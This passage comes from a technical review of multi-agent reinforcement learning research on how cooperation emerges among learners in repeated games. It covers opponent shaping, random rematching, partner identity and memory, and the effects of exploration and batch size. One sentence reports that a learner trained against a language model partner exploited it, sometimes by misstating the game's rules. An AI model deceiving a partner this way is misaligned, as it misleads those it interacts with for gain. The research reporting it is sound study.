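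More recent methods need less information about the partner or fit larger models. Piche and colleagues adapted one called Advantage Alignment to language models. An agent's advantage, A, measures how much better a move turned out for it than expected. In round t, the method replaces the agent's own advantage A¹ₜ with

A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ (γA¹ₜ₋₁ + γ²A¹ₜ₋₂ + …)

where A²ₜ is the partner's advantage and β sets the strength of the addition. If the agent has recently done well, the update reinforces moves that help the partner. If it has done badly, the update reinforces moves that hurt the partner. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, models trained this way averaged 2.96 points a round, close to full cooperation, whereas without the added term they averaged 1.0. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play. The method needs the partner's advantages during training, though not afterwards.

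Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents without a special shaping rule. The agents chose each move based on the whole history of a 100-round episode. In half of the episodes they played another learner, and in the other half a fixed strategy drawn at random. They weren't told which partner they had, so they learned to work it out and adapt during play. This adaptation made them open to extortion, and mutual extortion again turned into cooperation. Agents that never met the fixed strategies, or that were told their partner's identity at the start, ended up defecting. The result is especially relevant to credit assignment because the partner now adapts within the episode, so the consequences of that adaptation appear in the rewards that an ordinary learner already records.

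The most recent method learns its own update rule. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to adjust the policy of an agent, the shaper, after each match, using only the shaper's own payoffs and observations. Over 50 matches of 20 rounds against the same naive learner, the learner's cooperation rose from about half of the rounds to 92.9 per cent, while the shaper cooperated in only 16.4 per cent. When they replayed the matches with the shaper's final policy fixed from the start, the learner cooperated in just 14.1 per cent of rounds, so its cooperation had depended on how the shaper's policy changed between matches and not on the final policy alone. Two copies of the shaper cooperated with each other in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds. This success did not extend to the Coin Game, a grid world in which agents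 can take each other's coins, where the learned rule was practically ordinary REINFORCE.

### Shaping a partner that is rarely met

All of these experiments kept the shaper and its partner together for long stretches. Under random rematching, shaping faces two additional losses. Suppose that twenty agents each use a single policy towards everyone. One agent's games make up a nineteenth of the experience from which another agent learns, so a change in its conduct moves the other's learning step only a nineteenth as far as in a fixed pair. It also meets that agent in only a nineteenth of its own rounds and gets only that share of the benefit. The incentive to shape any one partner is therefore 1/361 of what it would be in a fixed pair. There are nineteen partners to shape, which brings the total back up to 1/19. (This is a heuristic calculation, and it leaves out the discounting of later meetings.)

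When an agent teaches its partner not to exploit others, the remaining benefit goes to the rest of the population, while the agent bears most of the burden. If agents recognise each other and keep a separate policy for every partner, what a partner learns from one agent no longer changes how it treats the others, and games with the others do not overwrite it. Shaping then works as in a fixed pair but takes about nineteen times as many rounds, so the 1,000 rounds that Lee and colleagues gave each pair would become 19,000.

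Meulemans and colleagues dealt with a related dilution. Their naive learners averaged over B parallel games before each update, so a single action had an effect of order 1/B on the update. The method compensated by counting the later gains in all B games, and versions without this correction ended in defection. But the shaper played in all of those games. In a rematched population it would miss most of them, and counting its own later gains more fully would not capture the gains that go to other agents.

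The closest experiment is *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi et al., 2023), which extended shaping to games with three to five players. The advantage of shaping over naive learning shrank as the number of players grew, especially in games that reward cooperation only if a majority takes part. Influence therefore weakened in larger groups, but the experiment did not test long gaps between meetings, because all the players took part in every round of each 1,000-episode trial.

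The newer methods would also need changes. If the agents in the experiment by Weis and colleagues had to split their 100 rounds among nineteen partners, each pair would meet only about five times, which leaves little evidence for inferring a strategy. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a version of Advantage Alignment for more than two agents. This version multiplies every other agent's advantage by the same sum of the agent's own past advantages, regardless of who caused them. Under random rematching, an agent that one partner had exploited could therefore learn to retaliate against the next partner.

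### Telling a missing incentive from failed learning

Knowing that a population of learners ended up defecting is not enough to explain why. Anastassacos and colleagues trained Q-learners that learned to defect both in fixed pairs and under random matching. But defection is the best response to a partner that always defects, so each learner may have responded correctly to its situation.

To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter can freeze a population that retaliates, compute the best response to it, and train a single learner against it. Because no other agent is learning, finding the best response is an ordinary single-agent problem. In a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and twenty agents, nineteen of which play Tit-for-Tat with each partner, the earlier formula gives defection as the best response at γ = 0.9 and cooperation at γ = 0.99. A learner that defects at γ = 0.9 has therefore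 made no mistake, but one that still defects at γ = 0.99 after ample training has failed to learn. If the single learner cooperates at γ = 0.99 but a population of such learners defects, the likely reason is that the agents never became retaliators.

The best response must be calculated for the return the learner actually maximises and the information it has. If the return ends before any pair meets again, as in the Chicken experiment by Rachum and colleagues, the designer has removed the incentive to avoid retaliation from the learner's objective, and a better algorithm for the same objective would not restore it.

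Piche and colleagues carried out much of this test for fixed pairs. They trained an ordinary learner against a frozen agent that had been trained with Advantage Alignment and played a strategy similar to Tit-for-Tat. Across eight runs, the learner came to cooperate. When the frozen partner was instead the language model GPT-OSS-120B, the same kind of learner discovered how to exploit it, sometimes by misstating the rules of the game. Ordinary reinforcement learning thus found cooperation when a partner enforced it, at least without other games in between.

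A population of only Tit-for-Tat players is a weak test, because an agent can do well by always cooperating without having learned what happens after a defection. Adding some unconditional defectors forces it to treat partners differently. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained single learners against fixed populations in a donation game with reputations. All methods did well where one constant policy was the best response. Against a mixture of a conditional cooperator and an unconditional defector, the standard methods settled on giving almost nothing. A method that traced the effects of each act through the other agents' responses reached about 99 per cent of the payoff from full cooperation, so the standard methods had missed an available reward.

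When each pair met only once per episode, the same method reached 79 per cent of the full-cooperation benchmark. That benchmark was not a best response computed for this pairing scheme, so the drop could come from a weaker incentive, harder learning, or both.

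## Recognising a partner: identity and memory

The Tit-for-Tat players of the last two sections recognised every partner and remembered how it had behaved at their previous meeting. An agent that cannot do this may still remember the last action that anyone took against it. The two kinds of memory are equivalent for a fixed pair but differ once partners change.

### The last action seen

Suppose agents A, B, C and D all start by cooperating, except that A defects by accident in round 1. Random rematching produces the pairs below. In the third column, each agent copies the last action it saw from anyone. In the fourth, it copies what its current partner did when they last met, and cooperates if they have never met.

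| Round | Pairs | Copying the last action seen | Copying this partner's last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–B, C–D | A defects against B | A defects against B |
| 2 | A–C, B–D | B defects against D | All cooperate |
| 3 | A–D, B–C | D defects against A | All cooperate |
| 4 | A–B, C–D | A defects against B | B defects against A |

If B remembers what each partner did, it waits until round 4 and retaliates against A, the agent that harmed it. If B remembers only the last action, it defects against D, which had done nothing. D then defects against A, and A defects against B a second time. The chance that B's response hits an agent other than A is two in three with four agents and 18 in 19 with twenty.

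Misdirected retaliation does not make defection any more profitable. If A defects once, the copying rule passes that defection from agent to agent. In each round, the agent due to retaliate meets A with probability 1/(N − 1), the same chance that the original victim would have had. A's expected loss and the threshold for deterring A are therefore the same as with partner-specific memory, provided that all the others follow the rule. An agent that always defects also earns the same under either rule, since in a population of twenty it can exploit nineteen cooperative responses before they run out.

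The bystanders pay for the difference. If everyone remembers individual partners, a permanent defector spoils only the games it plays itself, and the other nineteen agents go on cooperating with each other. If they remember only the last action, each exploited agent passes the defection on and the defector keeps adding new ones. After about 67 rounds on average, all twenty agents defect against everybody. (These are original calculations, for uniformly random pairing without further mistakes.)

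Learning also suffers. A learner that keeps a separate record for each partner will find no connection between defecting against partner B and B's later behaviour, because the punishment comes from another agent.

Most theory excludes this kind of confusion. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* notes that the usual models either give each individual one repeated game at a time or treat its games as independent. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018) dropped the assumption in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*. In their model, an agent keeps a separate memory for each partner, but with a probability called the crosstalk rate, it acts on its memory of the previous partner instead. A rate of 0 gives partner-specific memory and a rate of 1 gives memory of the last action only.

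At any crosstalk rate above 0, one permanent defector eventually turned a whole population of Tit-for-Tat players into defectors. Forgiveness limited the damage. Reiter and colleagues placed a defector among fifteen agents that always answered cooperation with cooperation and forgave a third of defections, with b = 3 and c = 1. When everyone played everyone, the forgiving agents earned more than the defector up to a crosstalk rate of 0.41. When the agents stood in a circle and played only their two neighbours, they earned more than the defector up to a rate of 0.85. With two partners, an agent that mixes them up still has an even chance of thinking of the right one, compared with a 1 in 15 chance when it has fifteen partners.

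More forgiveness isn't always better, because it also lets the defector earn more. As crosstalk increased from zero, the most robust level of forgiveness first rose and then fell. Beyond some point the agents could no longer stop defection from spreading, so they did better by limiting what the defector earned. The agents in this model follow fixed rules or imitate successful ones, so the results don't show whether learners would find the right level.

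### Identity without a record of conduct

Conversely, an agent can know whom it is facing but not what that partner did. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, gave 64 Q-learners a separate table entry for each opponent and no memory of past moves. When the learners cared only about their own payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma, all of them defected. In the main experiment, each agent carried a string of six artificial genes, and its reward included the opponent's payoff multiplied by the share of genes they had in common. Agents then cooperated with close relatives and defected against the rest. They learned who was related to them from rewards alone, without seeing anyone's genes.

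Recognition therefore let the agents discriminate, but it gave the selfish ones no reason to cooperate. Between learning updates, an agent that sees only a name treats that partner the same way at every meeting, so defecting against such an agent always scores higher in a Prisoner's Dilemma. These learners also had a discount factor of 0, so no later punishment could have deterred them. In Chicken, a name alone is useful because the better move depends on the opponent, with dove the better reply to a hawk and hawk the better reply to a dove.

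### Dominance hierarchies in Chicken

The Chicken experiment by Rachum and colleagues isolates this case because its agents saw only a number identifying their opponent. Each population had six agents, paired at random for each one-round episode. Each agent had its own neural network, which changed after every 512 episodes. The experiment covered 300 separately trained populations.

Nearly every pair settled into a stable relationship in which one agent usually played hawk and the other dove. Rachum and colleagues called an agent dominant if its share of hawk moves in the pair's games exceeded the other's by more than 0.55. The fifteen relationships in a population form a dominance hierarchy, similar to the pecking order among hens.

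The payoffs given earlier explain why the relationships became so lopsided. An agent whose opponent plays hawk with probability h earns −2h on average as a dove and 5 − 15h as a hawk, so it does better to attack when h is below 5/13, or about 38 per cent, and to yield when h is above that. Two agents that both attack 38 per cent of the time have no reason to change, but the balance is unstable. If one becomes slightly more aggressive, the other learns to yield, which makes aggression still more rewarding for the first.

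Chance determined which agent came out on top. The 300 populations produced 248 distinct hierarchies, and none appeared more than three times. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which, for example, A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. If each pair had settled its relationship independently, almost every hierarchy would have contained a cycle, because all but 720 of the 32,768 possible combinations of the fifteen relationships do. An agent that prevailed over one opponent must therefore have been more likely to prevail over others, perhaps because it used a single network against all five opponents and what it learned against one carried over to the rest.

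#### Blurring identity and passing on the hierarchy

To test whether the hierarchies depended on recognition, Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's number with a random one in some share of games. They trained ten populations at each level of accuracy from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The gap in aggressiveness between paired agents widened gradually as accuracy rose. But inequality does not strictly require recognition. By the same calculation, a population of six in which two agents always play hawk and four always play dove is stable even if the agents cannot tell each other apart. Recognition lets an agent yield to one opponent and attack the next, which a ranking with several levels requires.

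A further experiment moved some trained agents into a new population and gave the remaining numbers to untrained ones. With just two experienced agents present, the four newcomers reproduced the old hierarchy among themselves with a median fidelity of 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The measure excluded relationships involving experienced agents, so the newcomers had somehow acquired the old ranking of agents they had never seen play.

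The likely route is that each veteran attacked the numbers that used to rank below it and yielded to those that used to rank above. A newcomer that met a yielding veteran learned to attack, one that met an attacking veteran learned to yield, and both carried the habit into games with other newcomers. On this account the veterans can pass on the order of two newcomers only if at least one veteran ranked between them. In a linear hierarchy with two randomly chosen veterans, that is true half the time. If the other half of the relationships fall out by chance, the expected fidelity is 75 per cent, close to the reported figure. (This explanation and its estimate are original.)

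#### How rare is a rare meeting?

Any two of these agents met in only one round out of five, but each update used 512 episodes, so each pair met about 102 times before either policy changed. The opponent's strategy was in effect fixed during those games, which are enough to estimate its share of hawk moves to within about five percentage points. The learner can easily tell whether that share is above or below 38 per cent.

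Whether meetings are "rare" for a learner therefore depends on how many occur between updates, as well as on the re-encounter probability. With the same schedule, a pair would meet about 27 times per update in a population of twenty, but only about 5 times in a population of a hundred. Five games leave a margin of about 22 points, which is too wide to distinguish a timid opponent from a dangerous one. A designer could compensate by updating less often, or by making each update smaller so that evidence accumulates over several updates. The speed of change also matters. In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for some time and then moved to another. Rachum and colleagues also report this in a shorter version of the paper, which covers populations of up to twenty.

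#### Submission instead of retaliation

The victims of aggression in these populations mostly learned to submit rather than retaliate. An agent that fights back against a committed hawk immediately loses 8 points, and the episode ends before fighting back can bring any benefit. The same loss deters subordinates from disobeying. A dominant agent plays hawk whether or not the subordinate has disobeyed, although Rachum and colleagues describe these moves as punishment for disobedience. The deterrent works within a single round, and repeated meetings matter only because they teach each agent what to expect from the other.

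The group does fairly well when some agents submit to others. A settled pair earns 3 points in total, while two doves earn 0. In a linear hierarchy of six, the top agent averages 5 points a game and each rank below it gets 1.4 less, down to −2 at the bottom. If all six attacked everyone 38 per cent of the time, each would average about −0.8, so only the lowest-ranked agent is worse off under the hierarchy.

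Two agents could share the gains equally by taking turns at playing hawk, which would earn each of them 1.5 points a game. They would have to remember who yielded last time, and these agents could not. It is therefore unclear how much of the inequality comes from Chicken and how much from giving the agents names but no memory of the previous game.

### Identifiable and anonymous groups

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared people with learning agents and varied whether players could recognise one another. It used Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean the river. The 120 human participants played in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous condition, and half of the groups started with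 the anonymous one. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same, and people saw only their own bar.

The groups stayed together throughout, so their members were equally certain to meet again in both conditions. The conditions differed only in the members' ability to tell who had done what.

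Each condition had 120 actor-critic learners, which trained in groups of five drawn at random for every episode. The figures are averages per group and episode.

| | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| People: points earned | 1,227 | 982 |
| People: steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
| Agents: points earned | 604 | 339 |
| Agents: steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |

Groups of people earned 25 per cent more when their members were identifiable, and groups of agents earned 78 per cent more. The absolute scores of people and agents are not comparable because the two versions of the game had different episode lengths and growth rates. Both kinds of group also took turns at the river more evenly when their members were identifiable, which statistically accounted for about 29 per cent of the gain among people and 47 per cent among agents.

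These results cannot be attributed to recognition alone. For the human players, colours and contribution records appeared together, so either could have made the difference. Players in both conditions could also give up 4 points to fine another player 40, and a habitual free rider is easier to target if that player has its own colour. However, people said they worried more about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable (4.0 against 1.8 on a seven-point scale), which fits a concern for reputation better than a fear of fines.

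For the agents the problem goes deeper, since McKee and colleagues built the concern for reputation into their rewards. On top of the points for apples, each agent received

−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

where c is its own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group average. With α around 2.7 and β around 0.18, falling below the average cost an agent about fifteen times as much as exceeding it by the same amount. The formula contains no individual partner. An agent needs to know how much the group cleans, not who does the cleaning, and the anonymous condition weakened exactly that information by hiding the contributions of agents more than nine squares away. The model thus shows that agents with a built-in wish to keep up with the group clean more when they can see what the group does. It does not show that they learned to fear a particular partner's response.

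Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, returned to the same experiment and interpreted it more cautiously. They claim only that theirs is the first learning model to reproduce the effect of anonymity, not that reputation necessarily explains the human results. They expect that anonymity would not affect other methods for producing cooperation in Cleanup. The reciprocating agents of Eccles and colleagues, for instance, respond to how helpful others have been without needing to know who they are. If they are right, learning agents can cooperate in a small, stable group without recognising anyone, but such agents are poor models of people.

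### When identity makes cooperation harder

Two recent experiments found less cooperation when agents knew whom they were playing. In one, by Weis and colleagues, agents that were told their partner's identity ended up defecting. If the partner had a fixed strategy, the agent received the full list of that partner's probabilities of cooperating in every situation. If the partner was another learner, the agent received a signal that distinguished it from the fixed strategies. With this information, the agent no longer had to adapt during play, so its partner had no way to influence it.

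Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, tested whether knowing who the opponent is affects cooperation. Their 32 deep Q-learners chose partners for a Prisoner's Dilemma and saw the opponent's last 1, 5 or 10 moves. In half of the settings they also saw a code that identified the opponent. When the agents saw only one past move, adding the code significantly reduced mutual cooperation, to below 30 per cent of interactions at the end of training. When they saw 5 or 10 moves, cooperation stayed above 50 per cent and the code made no significant difference.

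Son and colleagues explain that the code helped defectors to pick out unconditional cooperators and avoid agents that retaliate. One past move is weak evidence of whether an agent will retaliate, so an exploiter benefits from a name it can associate with past rewards. The harm depends on agents being free to choose their partners, since under random rematching a defector could recognise a retaliator but not avoid it. The move histories also recorded how the opponent had behaved in general, not how it had treated the agent now facing it. No setting therefore linked a partner's name to its last move against the learner, which Tit-for-Tat needs in a changing population.

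## Fixed pairs and random rematching among trained learners

A fixed pair removes most of the obstacles described so far. If two learners in a fixed pair still end up defecting, long gaps between meetings and mistaken identity cannot be the reason.

### What a fixed pair can sustain

Geng and colleagues worked out which strategies are stable when two Q-learners play the donation game repeatedly and see both moves of the previous round. They assume both agents follow the same strategy, then calculate the value of cooperating and of defecting after each of the four possible outcomes. The strategy is stable if the move it prescribes has the higher value in all four cases. The same condition applies to actor-critic learners.

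The last two columns below apply these conditions to b = 3 and c = 1. With an exploration rate ε of 0.05, an agent picks its move at random in 5 per cent of rounds, so it makes the unintended move in 2.5 per cent.

| Strategy of both agents | Stable when exploration is very rare | b = 3, c = 1, very rare exploration | b = 3, c = 1, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | Always | Any γ | Any γ |
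| Grim trigger | γ > c/b | γ above 0.33 | γ between 0.36 and 0.98 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | γ > c/(b − c) | γ above 0.50 | γ above 0.57 |
| Tit-for-Tat | Never | Never | Never |
| Always-cooperate | Never | Never | Never |

The threshold for win-stay-lose-shift is higher than for grim trigger because the punishment lasts only one round. An agent that defects after mutual cooperation gets 3 points instead of 2. In the next round both agents defect because their moves differed, and the original defector gets 0 instead of 2. Both then cooperate again. The defector gains 1 point and loses 2 points a round later, so γ must be above 1/2 to deter defection.

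Tit-for-Tat fails for a different reason. It deters the partner, as the earlier calculation showed, but the agent that is supposed to retaliate has no reason to do so. An agent that cooperates with a Tit-for-Tat partner gets 1 point less now and 3 points more in the next round, whatever happened before. With γ = 0.9, it therefore does better to cooperate even when its partner has just defected. A Q-learner that discovers this starts cooperating unconditionally, and its partner can then learn to exploit it. If γ is below 1/3, the same calculation favours defecting every time.

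Under grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift, retaliation benefits the victim because both agents respond to the same event. After a lone defection, the defector will defect again in the next round, so a victim that cooperated would only lose another point.

### Why exploration undermines grim trigger

Grim trigger is stable in the table over a wide range of γ, but it produces little cooperation there. If ε is 0.05, one of the two agents defects by accident about once every 20 rounds. Cooperation then resumes only when both agents cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens about once in 1,600 rounds. In a game that never restarts, such a pair would cooperate in little more than 1 per cent of rounds. Two agents playing win-stay-lose-shift with the same exploration rate would both cooperate in about 90 per cent. (These shares are original calculations.)

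Very patient agents abandon grim trigger. When γ = 0.99 and a pair has fallen into mutual defection, an agent that offers to cooperate loses 1 point, but there is a 2.5 per cent chance that its partner cooperates by accident in the same round and cooperation resumes. The return to cooperation is worth about 53 points, so the chance of it, discounted by one round, is worth 1.3 points, more than the 1 point lost. The agent therefore learns to keep offering cooperation, which removes the permanent punishment that grim trigger depends on. At γ = 0.9 the return to cooperation is worth only about 15 points, so the chance of it is worth less than the 1 point lost.

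Greater patience can make a threat less credible, because a patient agent also cares more about ending the punishment. Win-stay-lose-shift has no such upper limit on γ.

### Pairs that end in defection

Since mutual defection is stable too, these conditions do not determine which outcome a pair will reach. Many pairs of selfish learners end up in mutual defection. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents on a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2. After each round the game continued with probability 0.9. The agents saw both previous moves and had recurrent networks, which can carry information through a whole episode. The baseline agents, which learned only from their own rewards, ended up defecting in every round.

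Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, also found that fixed pairs of policy-gradient learners with a one-round memory learned to defect almost immediately in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Geng and colleagues, by contrast, started 100 pairs of Q-learners with values that favoured defection after every outcome, and on average the pairs moved to win-stay-lose-shift. The payoffs may explain part of the difference. In any Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects against win-stay-lose-shift gains T − R now and loses R − P in the next round. The strategy can be stable only if the loss is larger than the gain. Both are 2 in Baker's game and with the payoffs that Merrill and McAvoy give (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), so no discount factor below 1 can make win-stay-lose-shift stable in either game. Geng and colleagues used b = 5 and c = 1, which makes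 the gain 1 and the loss 4.

Grim trigger would still be stable in the other two games for γ above 1/2, but two defectors are unlikely to learn it. This comparison is original, and it cannot be the whole explanation, because the studies also used different learning methods and Baker's agents could remember more than one round. Still, learners' chances of reaching cooperation differ greatly between versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even when the threat of retaliation is strong enough to sustain cooperation in all of them.

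### Starting values, exploration and batch size

Learners can also appear to cooperate when no threat exists. Geng and colleagues show this in a donation game without memory, where an agent cannot respond to anything its partner did and defection is always the better move. Two Q-learners with the same, sufficiently optimistic starting values nevertheless spend most of their time cooperating, provided that

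ε < 1 − √(c/b).

For b = 3 and c = 1, this means an exploration rate below about 0.42.

This happens because a Q-learner updates the value of its preferred move often and the value of the other move rarely. When the learners find through exploration that defection has a higher payoff, both switch to it. With both defecting, the value of defection falls quickly. The value of cooperation hardly changes because they seldom try it, so it is soon higher again and they switch back. With ε at 0.05, cooperation is the preferred move about 99 per cent of the time. More exploration would keep both values up to date and end the cooperation.

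A high rate of cooperation is therefore weak evidence that learners have understood a threat. An experimenter can test for this by raising the exploration rate or by starting the agents with low values. The 100 pairs passed the second test, since they began with defection as the preferred move everywhere. Their exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.01 during training. With γ at 0.999, grim trigger was not stable at that final rate, so win-stay-lose-shift was the only cooperative strategy in the table they could have settled on.

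Geng and colleagues attribute the agents' escape from defection, which is also stable, to chance. Each update uses a batch of B recorded moves, and the random part of the update shrinks in proportion to 1/√B. With a small batch, cooperation may by luck look good for long enough that both agents change their behaviour. An agent whose partner always defects will accurately estimate from a large batch that cooperation isn't worthwhile.

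Noise therefore has two opposite effects on learning. It hides the link between an act and later retaliation, as in the calculations on credit assignment, but it can also push two learners out of a state in which each already responds correctly to the other.

Geng and colleagues tested batch size directly in a Stag Hunt, a game in which cooperation is the best reply to cooperation and defection the best reply to defection. The payoffs were 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for a lone defector, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for a lone cooperator. Starting from defection, learners with smaller batches switched to cooperation sooner. Their approximation for rare exploration gives an escape rate proportional to

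exp[ −B(S − P)² / (α(R − S)²) ].

With these payoffs and a learning rate α of 0.1, every eight additional moves in the batch make an escape about 150 times rarer. The reverse transition, out of cooperation, is rarer still, so these learners would spend most of their time cooperating. These figures do not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is worthwhile only with a conditional strategy.

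### Uncertain shared rewards

Baker changed the rewards during training so that agents would meet partners with different motives. At the start of each episode, the method randomly selects which agents share rewards. With two agents, they share in half of the episodes and are purely selfish in the other half. When they share, each agent's reward is a randomly weighted average of its own points and its partner's. In Baker's game, an agent that cooperates loses 2 points and gives its partner 4, so cooperating raises its reward even in a single round if it puts more than a third of the weight on its partner's points. About three in four agents do so when rewards are shared.

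The agents see these weights only through random noise. Each agent also sees how noisy its information about each weight is, and the noise level differs between the two agents. An agent may therefore know little about whether its partner is a friend or an enemy, so the partner's moves become the best evidence. Baker expected this to produce agents that respond to how they are treated. The economists Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson had already shown in 1982 that uncertainty about the other player's type can produce cooperation even in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round.

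Baker tested the trained agents over ten rounds of the original game, without reward sharing or noise. They cooperated with copies of themselves. They also defected more often against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so their cooperation was not unconditional. Cooperation emerged sooner when the limit on the noise during training was higher. When agents that shared rewards did so almost equally and saw the weights without noise, reciprocity appeared in none of the ten runs. It was also crucial that the agents differed in what they knew and played some training games against earlier versions of themselves.

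The comparison of sharing rules used a lenient criterion for reciprocity, counting a policy as reciprocal if it defected just once more in ten rounds against the defector than against the cooperator. The tests also used trained policies that no longer learned. The results show that the agents reciprocated in the selfish game, but not that they would keep doing so if they continued to learn from selfish rewards alone. Whether they would may depend on the payoffs, which rule out win-stay-lose-shift as a stable strategy in this game.

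### New partners between repeated games

Variety can also come from the other members of a population, without any change in rewards. Merrill and McAvoy divided 50 selfish agents into 25 pairs. Each pair played a whole repeated game, and both agents then updated their strategies. Agents kept the same partner under fixed pairing, while all 50 were paired afresh under random rematching. With rematching, an agent had a 1/49 chance of getting any particular partner again.

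In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the randomly rematched agents also moved towards defection at first, but later reached a high level of cooperation. Random rematching led to higher average rewards in three other games as well. In one of them, repeated mutual defection damages the environment and lowers everyone's rewards. Fixed pairs learned to cooperate in this game about two-thirds of the time and earned an average reward just above −1, compared with −5 for mutual defection, while rematched populations reached full cooperation. The pattern held when agents estimated the effect of a change in strategy from 250 rounds of play instead of calculating it exactly, though learning took longer.

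The apparent reversal of the usual finding that random encounters lead to defection comes from a different matching rule. In the partner-choice experiments that Merrill and McAvoy criticise, randomly matched agents played a single round together. Here the partner changes only after a whole repeated game. If an agent defects, its partner can retaliate in the next round, so the incentive to cooperate is as strong as in a permanent pair.

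Merrill and McAvoy suggest that the earlier failures may have come from the single-round games, from Q-learning or from too little training, but they did not vary these factors one at a time. The single-round games alone could explain the failures, since they end before a partner can retaliate.

Random rematching here changes the experience agents learn from. Two permanent partners that have both learned to defect get no experience that would lead either to change. A rematched agent may next meet a partner that rewards cooperation, and its strategy then shifts towards cooperating. In a simulation of 100,000 learning rounds, Merrill and McAvoy saw the population drift towards extortion and defection before cooperation recovered. They credit the recovery to forgiving strategies, which often cooperate after being exploited.

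The recovery depends on enough variety among the starting strategies. Populations of ten or more agents began to reach cooperation consistently, whereas smaller ones usually ended in defection. Too much variety could also hurt, and populations did worst when Merrill and McAvoy drew starting strategies so extreme that many agents almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Small changes to such strategies barely affect an agent's reward, so the agent has little to learn from. Neural networks were more sensitive to the starting strategies. Populations of 50 networks reliably recovered from one fairly diverse set, but often failed when the strategies were more uniform.

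### Learning from everyone at once

In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026), every agent plays a long repeated game against every other agent and against itself in each learning step, so partners are not drawn at random. All agents then change their strategies at the same time, each in the direction that most improves its average payoff. Each agent uses one strategy for all its games, and the strategy is two numbers: the probability p of cooperating after the partner cooperates, and the probability q of cooperating after the partner defects. Wolfe and Plotkin call p reciprocity and q forgiveness.

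The difference r = p − q measures how strongly an agent responds to its partner's behaviour. If an agent cooperates once more, its partner will on average cooperate r times more. The extra act costs c and brings back br, so it pays only if

r > c/b.

When b = 3 and c = 1, a partner with p = 1 and q = 0.5 returns 1.5 points for each point a learner gives up, so cooperation is worthwhile. If q is 0.8 instead, the partner returns only 0.6 points, because it is so forgiving that a learner loses little by defecting.

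Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with random starting strategies and c/b = 1/2. When all agents learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39 around the same average, the population reached generous Tit-for-Tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives some defections, here about half. The population's average payoff was close to that of full cooperation.

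Both populations went through a phase in which forgiveness had almost disappeared. By then, fast learners had also lost most of their reciprocity, but some slow learners still had a high p. These slow learners made cooperation profitable for others, and once enough agents had become reciprocal, the whole population followed. Wolfe and Plotkin tested this explanation by changing the learning rates when the unforgiving phase began, and found that the outcome depended on how much reciprocity had survived. A population that entered the phase with unequal rates still reached cooperation after the researchers gave every agent the same, sufficiently low rate. One that entered with equal rates still ended in defection after they made the rates unequal.

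Unequal rates also helped the population recover after a disturbance. Wolfe and Plotkin moved random shares of the agents away from generous Tit-for-Tat in 500 simulations for each type of population. Every agent returned to full reciprocity in all 500 simulations with unequal rates, while no agent did in any of the 500 with equal rates.

All agents in Merrill and McAvoy's experiments also learn at the same rate, yet the rematched populations recover. This is probably because an agent that learns from one randomly drawn partner gets a noisy estimate of how its strategy would do against the whole population. Wolfe and Plotkin found that small random changes to the strategies also led a population with equal learning rates to something close to generous Tit-for-Tat. An isolated pair with the same kind of noise still ended in defection. Such a pair has no third agent that could preserve reciprocity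 while the two of them lose it. The pair also cannot learn win-stay-lose-shift, which Geng and colleagues' pairs found, because a strategy made up of p and q does not depend on the agent's own last move.

The two population studies explain the recovery differently. Merrill and McAvoy emphasise forgiveness, but in Wolfe and Plotkin's model, more forgiveness at the same p reduces the partner's incentive to cooperate, and the recovery starts from agents that reciprocate but don't forgive. Wolfe and Plotkin's explanation is better supported, because it follows from an explicit formula and from the experiment with switched learning rates. It may not apply to Merrill and McAvoy's games, where strategies also depend on the agent's own last move.

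Geng and colleagues also studied a population of this kind, with b = 5 and c = 1. Their learners chose among 100 ready-made strategies of the (p, q) type and valued each by its long-run payoff against the current population. The population moved from always-defect through Tit-for-Tat to generous Tit-for-Tat. It then cycled among generous Tit-for-Tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of Tit-for-Tat, while cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent. Tit-for-Tat was thus a step towards cooperation, although two learners that choose individual moves cannot settle on it.

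The table compares the matching rules and the outcomes for selfish learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Study | Who plays whom | When the partner changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, baseline | Two agents | Never | Defection |
| Geng and colleagues, pairs | Two agents | Never | From defection to win-stay-lose-shift |
| Merrill and McAvoy, fixed | 25 permanent pairs | Never | Defection |
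| Merrill and McAvoy, random | 25 pairs, drawn afresh | After a whole repeated game | Cooperation after an initial decline |
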